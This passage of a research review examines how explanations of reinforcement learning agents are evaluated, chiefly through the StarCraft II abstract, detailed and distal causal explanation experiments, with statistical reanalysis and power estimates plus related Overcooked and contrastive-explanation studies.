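A rubric, which describes what each score means, could make ratings of detail more precise. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rate surrogate models of an agent's policy. Two of the rubric's 15 questions concern how much an explanation should include. To get full marks for "transparency", an explanation must include all the details relevant to the decision, in a form simple enough to check. To get full marks for "selective", it must include mostly relevant details, and it gets the lowest score if it has so many unnecessary ones that a reader can't tell which matter.

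These aims can conflict. Suppose dirty charging contacts change the delivery robot's plan once in a thousand trips. An explanation that omits the contacts is not fully transparent, but one that includes them gives a visitor another detail they don't need. Averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off.

In the published scores, however, transparency and selectiveness mostly rise and fall together. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, ORCAID's rules scored 4.3 for transparency and 4.0 for being selective, against 2.2 and 1.5 for an ordinary decision tree. ORCAID needed only four rules, while the tree had more than 200 lines, so the rules were easier to check and less cluttered. The two qualities are more likely to conflict when the explanations being compared are already compact. The raters were six language models, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave the comparison with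 human judgement to future work.

Other researchers deliberately leave out human judgement. *XRL-Bench* (2024) argues that human ratings can reward persuasiveness, because people tend to favour simple explanations. It instead uses computed measures of fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the agent) and stability (how little it changes between similar situations). These measures can expose a false explanation, but they can't determine which of two true explanations, one short and one long, would help a person more.

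### Awareness, workload and teamwork

People who work beside an agent have to follow what it is doing while they do their own job. Researchers call this situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A common test pauses the task, hides the screen and asks about each level. For the delivery robot, the questions could be:

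- Perception: how full is the battery?
- Comprehension: is that enough for the third floor?
- Projection: where will the robot go next?

A person can do well at one level and poorly at another. An explanation full of numbers might help people remember that the battery is at 30 percent without helping them see that this is too low. The pauses interrupt the work, and people may know the answers without using them. The Minecraft experiments described later use this kind of test.

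Workload questionnaires measure how hard an explanation is to follow. In the best known, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Their ratings may show that one explanation is more tiring than another, which a prediction test would miss if both explanations led to equally good predictions.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest answer time as another indicator of mental effort, though a very noisy one. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who read the sentence about the next action spent longer on correct answers than on wrong ones. Towers and colleagues think these participants used the time to imagine how the action might serve each goal. Slow answers can therefore reflect useful thought as well as confusion.

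The most direct measure is how well the person and the agent perform together. A team's score is usually easy to record, but it can be high without any explanation because the person is skilled or the agent completes most of the task. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations in any study. They also propose counting the times teammates attempt the same job or block each other's way. These conflicts are harder to measure but closer to the problems an explanation might prevent.

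### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. When a study finds no improvement, their method distinguishes between a poor explanation and a task that left little room for one to help.

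Suppose a colleague has to decide whether to give the delivery robot an urgent parcel or carry it herself. The robot is on time in 60 percent of cases. An on-time delivery by the robot is worth 10, a late one is worth −20, and carrying the parcel herself is worth 2.

- Knowing only the 60 percent, she would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from the robot, so she should always carry the parcel and earn 2.
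- An ideal decision-maker who could tell from the battery and the distance whether the robot would arrive would earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.
- Without an explanation, she uses the robot on every good occasion and on half of the bad ones, and earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4.
- With an explanation, she uses it on only a quarter of the bad ones, and earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6.

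The theoretic value of explanation is the most that anyone could gain from using all the information about the case, here 6.8 − 2 = 4.8. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain her own judgement has not already captured, 6.8 − 2.4 = 4.4. The behavioural value is the improvement the explanation actually brings, 4.6 − 2.4 = 2.2, which is half of the human-complementary value.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the facts of the case and the AI's prediction, because the explanation is a function of those two things alone. It can help real people because they don't use all the information in front of them. By this standard, an extra detail is worth including only if it helps someone use information they would otherwise have missed.

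They reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. If the experiment had compared the AI's highlights only with no explanation, the whole 10 points would have seemed to come from the choice of words. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed, which the researchers could have found out before running the experiment.

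The method requires a decision with a measurable payoff, which someone watching a StarCraft agent may not have. When there is such a decision, the method can also show how much detail is enough. Guo and colleagues gave a language model between one and five of another model's most important internal features and had it judge whether that other model had learned from toxic comments. Three features already contained nearly all the useful information, yet the judge's improvement grew from 2 points with three features to 4 with five. Extra detail can therefore help a decision-maker who has not made full use of the first few details. People, unlike a language model, might get bored by a longer list.

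## The direct comparison: 120 people watching StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 people that combined task prediction with ratings of satisfaction and trust. It appears to be the only experiment to compare an abstract and a detailed causal explanation of the same reinforcement learning agent. People who read the abstract version predicted the agent slightly better, but the difference and the groups were too small to show which version helps more.

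### What each group saw

Madumal and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly among four conditions. Everyone watched the same agent play the simplified StarCraft II match, with different explanations:

- **No explanation:** the video clips alone.
- **Relevant variable:** a sentence of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P", with a graph of states and actions.
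- **Abstract causal:** an explanation from the action influence model, in which the agent has four actions, such as building barracks.
- **Detailed causal:** an explanation from the same kind of model, with the graph "augmented to include atomic actions".

The published 2020 paper describes the detailed version only with that phrase. In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2019, Madumal and colleagues give one example, splitting the task of building barracks into selecting a worker, selecting the type of building and choosing its position.

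The detailed version therefore divides actions more finely, but it doesn't restore intermediate causes missing from the abstract version, because this graph has few of them. More barracks lead to more troops, which destroy enemy units and buildings, so even the minimally complete explanation of building barracks covers the whole chain. The same is true of building a supply depot. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an explanation skips the middle of a long chain.

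Finer actions probably also made the text longer and crowded the graph shown with each causal explanation. Without a published sample, nobody can separate the effect of finer actions from the effect of having more to read.

### The relevant-variable baseline

Madumal and colleagues took the relevant-variable sentences from a template in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). The original template also gives the number of times an action can be expected to lead to a certain situation, and adds that this number is higher, or lower, than for any other action. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a system prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Its reason for staying silent at one point is that this will lead to clean, dry hands "about 0.71 times", which is higher than for any other action.

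The StarCraft sentence has neither the number nor the comparison. For building a supply depot, it could read "Building a supply depot is likely to increase the number of supply depots", which anyone could guess from the action's name. This form is closer to an older method by Elizalde and colleagues, which picks out the single variable that an action affects most. Khan and colleagues distinguish their own method from that one because theirs can use several variables and looks more than one step ahead.

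Khan and colleagues also have a rule for how many sentences an explanation needs. They add up the expected reward from the situations the explanation mentions and assume the worst possible reward for everything it leaves out. If the total still exceeds the value of every other action, the explanation is sufficient, and they look for the shortest one that passes. In a system that advises students on courses, one sentence was enough in 134 of 182 starting states, and the other 48 needed two. The states that needed two tended to involve closer decisions. Their second-best action was worth 81 percent as much as the best one on average, compared with 46 percent where one sentence was enough.

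When 37 students each judged three of these explanations, they said in 59 percent of cases that they understood them without any other information. Most of those who wanted more asked either to see the same figures for other actions, so they could compare them, or to know how the system had calculated its probabilities. The StarCraft baseline left out this kind of comparison between actions. Causal explanations did better than that baseline, which shows that they are better than a very minimal alternative, but not that they are better than Khan and colleagues' full method.

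### Watching, asking and predicting

The experiment took about 40 minutes and paid $8.50. Its clips came from a 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. There were four phases:

1. **Training.** Participants watched five clips to learn to tell the agent's actions apart. Anyone who then failed to identify the actions could not continue.
2. **Explanations.** They watched five 15-second clips, each with a written description of the scene. They could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, as many times as they liked. After each clip they rated the explanations.
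3. **Predictions.** They took the prediction test described earlier, with four clips of familiar behaviour and four of novel behaviour.
4. **Trust.** They rated how far they trusted the agent.

In the 2019 version, Madumal and colleagues also mention that the explanations stayed visible while people made their predictions. People didn't have to remember them, which may have helped the detailed explanations, since longer explanations are usually harder to remember.

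Because participants chose their own questions, two people in the same group could have read different explanations. In the abstract group, the number of questions people asked had no statistically significant correlation with their scores (p = 0.33). But with only 30 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a weaker one.

Madumal and colleagues excluded people who spent no more than a few seconds on the explanations and tasks, and people whose written reasons for their predictions were gibberish or only one or two words long. These are sensible checks on paid online work, but the minimum time could hide a drawback of detailed explanations. If a crowded explanation makes more people give up reading, excluding those people leaves only the ones who coped with it. The published paper doesn't include the number of exclusions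 in each group, so readers can't check whether this happened.

### The scores

The scores are out of 16, with 2 points for each correct prediction.

| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.003. If the explanations had made no difference, averages this far apart would turn up about three times in a thousand experiments. Madumal and colleagues then compared every pair of groups:

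| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract − none | 2.400 | 0.534 to 4.265 | 0.006 |
| Abstract − relevant variable | 1.966 | 0.101 to 3.832 | 0.034 |
| Detailed − none | 1.666 | −0.198 to 3.532 | 0.097 |
| Detailed − relevant variable | 1.233 | −0.632 to 3.098 | 0.316 |
| Abstract − detailed | 0.733 | −1.132 to 2.598 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variable − none | 0.433 | −1.432 to 2.298 | 0.930 |

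These figures come from Tukey's method, which widens the intervals and raises the p-values to account for making six comparisons. Without this adjustment, comparing four equally good explanations would produce at least one "significant" difference about one time in five.

The paper contains two small errors, neither of which affects the conclusions. The text swaps the p-values for the abstract version's two significant comparisons, but the sizes of the differences confirm that the table is right. The differences in the table also imply an average of 10.93 for the abstract group, not the reported 10.90.

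Each group made 240 predictions. The abstract group scored 22 points more in total than the detailed group, which is equivalent to changing 11 wrong predictions to right ones. Its lead over the group without explanations is equivalent to changing 36 wrong predictions.

People who saw only the video also seem to have learned something. They scored 8.53 points, well above the 5.3 or so that guessing would have earned if the answer options were the same as in a later 90-person experiment. That experiment, which had no detailed version, offered three actions plus "I don't know" (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020, *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

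### Why the abstract version has not been shown to be better

The abstract version significantly beat both baselines, and the detailed version did not significantly beat either. These p-values don't measure how far apart the abstract and detailed groups' scores are, so they don't show that abstract explanations work and detailed ones don't.

The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this mistake in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005). Researchers find that one effect is significant and another is not, then try to explain the difference without checking whether it is itself significant. His later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that even a large gap between two p-values may not mean much. Most researchers would consider p = 0.005 very strong evidence and ignore p = 0.2. The first effect is 2.81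 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.28. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated.) If the two results come from identical experiments, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, so they are only about 1.1 of these larger standard errors apart.

In the StarCraft experiment, both causal versions have the same baseline, so subtracting one lead from the other removes it:

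(abstract − none) − (detailed − none) = 2.400 − 1.666 ≈ 0.73

The difference between the abstract and detailed groups has a p-value of 0.735. Its interval runs from a 1.1-point lead for the detailed version to a 2.6-point lead for the abstract one. The data are therefore compatible with detail helping a little, making no difference, or hurting enough to cancel the whole benefit of an explanation.

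The group given detailed explanations did not score significantly higher than the group given none, but this result also depends on the correction for making six comparisons. Without the correction, the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.02, which would usually count as significant. The correction is appropriate when researchers test every pair, but anyone who had compared only these two groups and got the same scores would probably have reported that the detailed explanations worked.

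Madumal and colleagues hypothesized that the abstract group would score at least as high as the detailed group, and they "reject" this hypothesis because the difference was not significant. Their wording is confusing, because rejecting the hypothesis would mean that the detailed group did better, although its average was lower. They can conclude only that they found no clear difference.

A later survey of the field, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the action influence model improved task prediction and satisfaction but not trust. It doesn't mention that there was a detailed version.

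### How many people it would take

Madumal and colleagues report no power calculation, which estimates how many people an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. The figures below are this report's rough estimate, calculated from the paper's published intervals.

Every interval in the table extends 1.865 points either side of the difference. With four groups of 30, Tukey's method sets this distance at about 3.69 × *s* / √30, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary within a group. Solving for *s* gives

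*s* ≈ 1.865 × √30 / 3.69 ≈ 2.77 points

One value of *s* can be used for all four groups because a test in the 2019 version found no significant difference in how much their scores varied (p = 0.65).

The gap between the abstract and detailed groups is then 0.733 / 2.77 ≈ 0.26 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of this size small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold, an experiment with only these two groups would need the following number of people in each:

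*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.77 / 0.733)² ≈ 224

That is more than seven times the 30 people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. An experiment that kept all four groups and Tukey's method would need about 330 people per group.

With 30 people per group, a simple comparison of the two groups had about a 17 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, or about 6 percent with Tukey's allowance. For the simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance, the difference would have had to be about 2 points, which is one more prediction right instead of wrong per person. The experiment had a good chance of finding that causal explanations beat no explanation, but it was too small to reliably distinguish two fairly similar causal explanations.

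The calculation assumes that the true difference equals the observed one, which is only an uncertain estimate. If the true difference were half as large, an experiment would need four times as many people. A difference that small might also not matter in practice. Before running a larger experiment, researchers would have to decide how many extra correct predictions would justify leaving out the detail.

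### Whether this kind of detail could have helped

The result also depends on the task, which was to predict the agent's next action. Selecting a worker is a step in building either barracks or a supply depot, so knowing about this step doesn't help participants predict which building comes next. The position of the barracks doesn't help either. These details were therefore unlikely to raise the scores much.

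Detailed explanations could help with tasks that the experiment didn't test. Someone predicting where the agent will build needs to know how it picks a position, and a developer trying to find out why construction keeps failing may need to see each small step.

Other details might have been more useful in the prediction test, such as the number of supply depots at which the agent would switch to building barracks. The template for abstract explanations omits this number, and adding atomic actions does not supply it.

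Extra detail might matter most for novel behaviour, because people can't just match a clip to one they have seen. Madumal and colleagues plot the scores for familiar and novel clips separately and report that people did slightly worse on the novel ones. They don't report whether the gap between the abstract and detailed groups differed between the two kinds of clip. Each person made only four predictions about novel clips, so this comparison would have been even less reliable than the overall one.

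A recent criticism by Zhang and colleagues raises doubts about both versions. They argue that causal links tied to actions teach people little in strategy games with many units. For example, if attacking units can only attack, the link from "attacking units" to "enemy base" appears whenever they are destroying a base, which a viewer can already see. The abstract group scored 2.4 points higher than people who only watched, which is evidence against a strong form of this claim, at least in a simplified match with four actions. But the criticism fits atomic actions well. If building always starts with selecting a worker, telling people so reveals nothing about the agent's strategy.

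### Satisfaction, trust and experience with the game

People rated the explanations from 1 to 5 after each of the five clips. The published figures show how far the abstract version's average rating was above those of the two baselines:

| Rating | Lead over no explanation | p | Lead over relevant variable | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.707 | 0.061 | 0.873 | 0.012 |
| Sufficiently detailed | 0.746 | 0.039 | 1.013 | 0.002 |
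| Satisfying | 0.633 | 0.082 | 0.740 | 0.029 |
| Understandable | 0.326 | 0.497 | 0.400 | 0.316 |

The detailed version's ratings appear only in a plot, without such figures. If people had rated it as more complete but predicted no better, this would have suggested that the detail made them feel better informed.

The abstract version had its largest lead over the relevant-variable sentences in the rating for sufficient detail, so an explanation can be abstract compared with one version and still give people noticeably more than another. In all four ratings, people scored the relevant-variable sentences slightly lower than no explanation. The differences are small, between 0.07 and 0.27 points, and may be due to chance. They could also mean that a sentence with almost no content annoys people more than no explanation does.

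The abstract group predicted the agent's behavior better than either baseline group, but did not rate the explanations it received as significantly more understandable. The ratings alone would have given little sign of the improvement in understanding measured by the prediction test.

Madumal and colleagues had also expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more, but none of the four trust ratings differed significantly between the groups. The causal versions had high average ratings. The researchers suggest that people may need to interact with the agent for longer before their trust changes.

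Experience with StarCraft II had no significant correlation with prediction scores either (p = 0.45). On average, participants rated their experience with the game at 2.02 out of 5 and their experience with games in general at 3.38. Madumal and colleagues suggest that knowing the game may not have helped because their scenario differed from the standard one. The correlation doesn't show whether experienced players and beginners benefit from different amounts of detail. A beginner might need to be told that a worker has to build the barracks, which a regular player already knows. Researchers would have to compare the two versions separately for beginners and experienced players to find out, which would require even larger groups.

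Madumal and colleagues leave the choice of the right level of abstraction to future work in the 2019 version of their paper, but in the published version they propose fitting explanations to what the listener already knows.

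## Adding the next step: the distal explanation experiments

The 120-person experiment varied how finely an explanation divided the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues later tried adding another kind of detail to explanations, the action that the agent's current action makes possible. They got the idea from a study in which 30 people explained the StarCraft agent in their own words.

Madumal and colleagues divided the 30 people evenly into three groups. One saw no explanations, one saw relevant-variable sentences and one saw causal explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips, predicted the agent's next action after each one and typed an explanation. The researchers tagged every concept in the resulting 240 explanations. People mentioned the agent's actions and features of its situation most often. References to time came third and typically concerned something the agent would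 do later. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". People who had seen no causal explanations also gave causes.

The instructions probably account for some of these references to the future. People typed each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were already thinking about what would come next. If they had been asked only "why did it do that?", they might have mentioned later actions less often. The count also measures how people explain an agent, which may differ from what they need to hear to understand one.

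### Enabling an action

The later actions fitted the pattern of an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. It is one of five kinds of causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues distinguish. For example, barracks enable the agent to train troops, and training produces an army. The barracks produce no troops until the agent trains them.

An explanation from an action influence model can leave out that second action. It links variables, so it may connect barracks to troops and troops to destroyed enemies without mentioning that the agent has to train the troops. Madumal and colleagues call the missing action the distal action and define it as the one that depends most on the current action. A distal explanation is a causal explanation that includes the distal action.

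### How the program finds a reason and a next action

The program needs a reason for the current action and a prediction of the distal action. It gets the reason from a decision tree that serves as a surrogate for the agent. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends at a "leaf" that specifies an action. The program trains the tree on states and actions recorded while the agent was learning.

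A tree that grows freely can ask a great many questions before it reaches an action, and an explanation that listed them all would overwhelm people. Madumal and colleagues therefore allow only as many leaves as there are actions. The StarCraft agent has four actions, so its tree has four leaves. The split values shown in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* amount to these rules:

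| Troops | Barracks | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build a supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train troops |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

To explain an action, the program first collects the variables the tree checked on the way to it. For a supply depot, these are troops and barracks. It then keeps only the variables that lie on the action's causal chain in a hand-drawn action influence model. Supply depots lead to troops but not to barracks, so only troops remain. The explanation is that the agent has 4 troops and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

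This filter can remove the fact that determined the agent's choice. When the agent has five troops or fewer, it builds either a depot or more barracks, depending on how many barracks it has. A person who hears only that it has four troops can't tell which it will build.

When a user asks "why not build barracks?", the answer includes the missing fact, because the program then uses the causal chain of the alternative action, which begins with barracks. The program moves the values that the tree tests just past their boundaries to find when the tree would give a different action. The agent builds a depot when it has 3 barracks but would build barracks at 1.99, and the program contrasts those two numbers in its answer.

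A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. It learns to predict only the next action on the same causal chain. The explanation includes this prediction only if the predicted action belongs to the current action's chain. Madumal and colleagues use this approximation because a model-free agent has no model of the environment in which to look up which actions enable which. They report how well the tree predicts the agent's actions but give no comparable figure for the network.

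Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, takes information about the future from the agent's own calculations. Towers proves that an action value can be split into the reward expected at each future step. The delivery robot's value of 9 for charging would become 0 for the first step and 9, after discounting, for the second. Its value of −11 for leaving at once would fall entirely on the first step. This method shows when the agent expects a reward, but not which action will bring it.

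### What the longer answer adds

Suppose the StarCraft agent has 10 troops and is training more, and somebody asks why it didn't build barracks. Madumal and colleagues give two answers, paraphrased here:

| Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|
| Training is more desirable because it gives the agent more troops, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. | The agent has fewer troops than the optimal number, 18. Training is more desirable because it enables an attack, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. |

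The longer answer adds a threshold (18 troops), the agent's current shortfall and its next action (attack). Together these come close to a rule that the agent will keep training until it has more than 18 troops and then attack. Someone who works out this rule can predict what the agent will do in many situations.

However, the word "optimal" is misleading. The surrogate tree switches from training to attacking at eighteen, but the method doesn't show that eighteen is the best size for an army.

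The printed number is also the wrong one for the question. The tree would lead to barracks only if the agent had 5 troops or fewer, and the program calculates that threshold while working out the answer. The printed text explains why the agent is training rather than attacking, which is more useful for predicting its next move but doesn't tell the user what would have led to barracks.

### A small tree and a large one

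Limiting the tree could have made it a poor imitation of the agent, so Madumal and colleagues grew a second tree without a limit and compared how often each correctly predicted the agent's action. The last column gives the best result from their earlier structural equations.

| Environment | Limited tree (%) | Unlimited tree (%) | Best equations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 96.8 | 97.1 | 86.0 |
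| MountainCar | 88.7 | 86.8 | 69.7 |
| Taxi | 82.4 | 86.2 | 74.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 68.0 | 69.3 | 56.9 |
| StarCraft II | 97.4 | 86.0 | 94.7 |

The unlimited tree was better in four environments, but never by more than 4 percentage points. In StarCraft it was 11 points worse, and even the equations did better. It had probably fitted chance patterns in the training records, a common problem with trees that grow until every leaf contains a single action. Its extra detail would have made explanations longer and, in StarCraft, less faithful to the agent.

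The limited tree has one leaf per action, so it can give only one set of conditions for each action. Suppose the delivery robot charges when its battery won't cover the next trip, and also every night when there are no parcels. A tree with a single leaf for charging can't represent both reasons separately, so some explanations would give the wrong one. The limited tree also mispredicts about a quarter of actions in LunarLander and a third in BipedalWalker. The experiment with people used StarCraft II, where the tree predicts best.

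### Ninety people and three scenarios

Madumal and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, after excluding 16 who failed their checks. They used the StarCraft II software to create three scenarios:

- **Adversarial:** the simplified StarCraft match from the 120-person experiment.
- **Rescue:** the agent has to find a missing unit and fly it back to base, using an armed unit to protect the aircraft from enemies.
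- **Collaborative:** the agent controls one side of a divided map and the participant is responsible for the other. Together they have to construct a series of buildings that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

Each participant went through all three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Within each scenario, a different group of 30 people saw each of these conditions. In each scenario, participants watched four clips and could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about them. They then answered a question about each of four new clips, choosing from three actions and "I don't know". The session took about 50 minutes and paid $8.50, plus 50 cents for each correct answer above ten out of twelve.

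The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The p-values compare the distal and causal groups, first by the proportion of correct answers and then by a t-test on people's scores.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | p (proportions) | p (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.297 | 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

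(One row of the published results gives the causal group 50 percent in the adversarial scenario, but the test statistic in that row fits 53 percent, the figure printed elsewhere in the same table.)

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. The test of proportions overstates the evidence because it counts one person's four answers as if they came from four people. The t-test avoids this by using one score per person, and it gives the same conclusions about distal explanations.

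The distal version's lead probably varies by scenario, although, as in the previous experiment, a significant result in one scenario and not in another isn't enough to show this. Dividing each lead by its t-value gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for every scenario, so the difference between two leads has a standard error of about √(7² + 7²) ≈ 10 points. The distal version led by 31 points in the collaborative scenario and by 7 in the adversarial one, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors. The gap between the collaborative and rescue leads is 22 points, or a little over two standard errors. This calculation is rough and ignores that the same people took part in all three scenarios.

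Causal explanations also helped more in the adversarial scenario than in the collaborative one. In the adversarial scenario, they accounted for 15 points of the 22-point advantage that distal explanations had over no explanation. In the collaborative scenario, they accounted for only 4 of 35 points, so almost all of the benefit came from what the distal version changed.

### Satisfaction with the two explanations

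People rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four questions from the satisfaction scale. This table shows the percentage who gave the top rating, with the causal version first and the distal version second.

| Rating | Adversarial | Rescue | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 → 56 | 35 → 33 | 20 → 40 |
| Sufficiently detailed | 40 → 56 | 34 → 35 | 18 → 41 |
| Satisfying | 40 → 46 | 36 → 29 | 23 → 42 |
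| Understandable | 39 → 46 | 37 → 35 | 19 → 42 |

All four differences were significant in the collaborative scenario. The only other significant difference was for sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.014), and it would not remain significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

Madumal and colleagues say that the ratings mirror the prediction results, and suggest that people rate an explanation highly when they feel they understand the agent. This fits two of the scenarios. In the rescue scenario, however, people with distal explanations scored 9 percentage points higher but gave slightly fewer top ratings on three of the four questions. None of these differences is significant.

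The distal version's top ratings in the collaborative scenario, 40 to 42 percent, are about as high as the causal version's in the adversarial scenario. The gap between the two versions in the collaborative scenario is large because so few people were pleased with the causal version, which also barely improved their answers. The causal explanations may have been unusually bad in this scenario, rather than the distal ones unusually good.

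The length of the causal chain could explain this. The collaborative task requires a series of buildings before the elite unit, so its chains are probably longer than those in the adversarial scenario. Short causal explanations leave out the middle of a chain, which would remove more of what people needed in the collaborative task. Naming the next action restores one of the missing steps.

### Whether people have to act on the next step

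The collaborative result could also mean that knowing the next step helps mainly when people have to act on it. A spectator can wait and see what the agent does, but a partner who doesn't know its plan may build the wrong thing.

The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from several others. In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, participants answered "What will the agent do next?". In the collaborative scenario, they answered "What would you do next?", so a correct answer meant choosing a good action themselves rather than predicting the agent's. If the agent's current action enables one that the participant has to take, an explanation that names the enabled action is close to an instruction, which the participant could follow without a better mental model of the agent.

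The two versions also choose their causes differently. The causal version uses equations that describe the environment, and the distal version uses a tree that imitates the agent. The threshold of 18 comes from the tree, so the threshold might help people even if the explanation didn't mention an attack. An experiment could test this with four versions: the causal explanation alone, with a threshold, with a next action, and with both. Testing all four on spectators and partners, with the same question, would show whether having to act matters.

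Madumal and colleagues note another possibility, that common sense about fighting and rescuing may have affected people's answers. In the rescue scenario, people got 62 percent right with no explanation, which left less room for improvement. This doesn't account for the adversarial scenario, where people without explanations did worse than in the collaborative one. Madumal and colleagues leave the cause open and call for further research.

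Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) test the next step on its own more directly in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*. In their experiment, 87 people played Overcooked with a reinforcement learning agent. In this video game, two players share a kitchen and have to cook and serve soup without getting in each other's way. A separate neural network predicted the agent's next three actions, which the game drew as arrows on the kitchen floor. The arrows showed no causes, goals or thresholds. Other groups saw random arrows or none.

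The predicted actions significantly raised the team's reward in four of the five kitchens, and random arrows gave no such benefit. In the fifth kitchen the predictions made no difference, even though they were right about 80 percent of the time, more often than in most of the others. One player there could fill the pots while the other served, and their routes hardly crossed. Wang and colleagues watched recordings of the games and found that most teams divided the work this way. These players' moves didn't depend on what their partner did next, so accurate predictions of the partner's next move didn't help them.

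But spectators can also benefit from information about the future. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, also part of Towers's thesis, people only had to identify the agent's goal, and they did so significantly better with explanations of its future. In the StarCraft scenarios without collaboration, the distal version also had the higher average both times. Acting on the next step may increase the benefit, but it may not be necessary.

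Having to act does not guarantee a benefit either. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) also used Overcooked, in a kitchen where the players constantly have to coordinate. The agent's upper layer picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and its lower layer makes the movements. The game announced the current subtask in text or speech, for example when the human was in the way. Across 38 people, the average score was 114 with announcements and 125 without them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with announcements and 4.6 without them, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). The experiment was large enough to detect only large effects.

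Differences between the two Overcooked experiments might explain the results. Wang and colleagues ran the game at half the speed, which gave people more time to react, and put the arrows where people were already looking. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, several people who received text announcements didn't notice them until late. Most of the 38 participants also played video games often, and may have worked out how to coordinate without help.

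The agent could also announce one subtask and then do another, because it chose its subtask again at every time step. One participant noticed this and began watching the agent's actions instead of reading its announcements. People who heard the announcements spoken rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them as text and 4.7 for those who got no announcements. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken intention sounds like a commitment, so it is more annoying when the agent breaks it, although the quality of the computer voices may also have contributed to the low rating.

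Fernandes and Sardinha also concluded from participants' comments that people wanted to know what the agent would do after its current subtask. A distal explanation adds this information. But an agent that chooses again at every moment has no plan to report, so any later action in its explanation is a prediction, and a partner who relies on it will sometimes be in the wrong place.

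## Experiments comparing complete, shortened and combined explanations

People who study an agent without working beside it can give its explanations their full attention, so experiments with them are better for finding out which content is useful. But few of the explanations in these experiments are causal, so the results are only indirect evidence about how much of a causal chain to include.

### Leaving out what people already know

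Someone who knows how an old delivery robot behaves may only need to hear where the new one differs. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared this kind of explanation, called contrastive, with a complete one. Participants first memorized how a player called Alice moves through a maze of 20 by 20 squares. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if her way is blocked. Participants then saw a second player's policy as a decision tree and predicted that player's move from a marked square. In the complete tree, every branch ended in an action. In the contrastive tree, a branch ended in "same as Alice" wherever the two players would make the same move.

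Both trees give the player's moves without reasons, so neither is a causal explanation. The player also had no goal to explain, because the researchers generated its rules at random instead of training an agent.

A contrastive explanation isn't always the shorter one. Two invented players show why, if we ignore the obstacles:

- The first copies Alice, except that he moves right in the four leftmost columns. The contrastive explanation needs only that exception, while the complete one also has to spell out Alice's rule.
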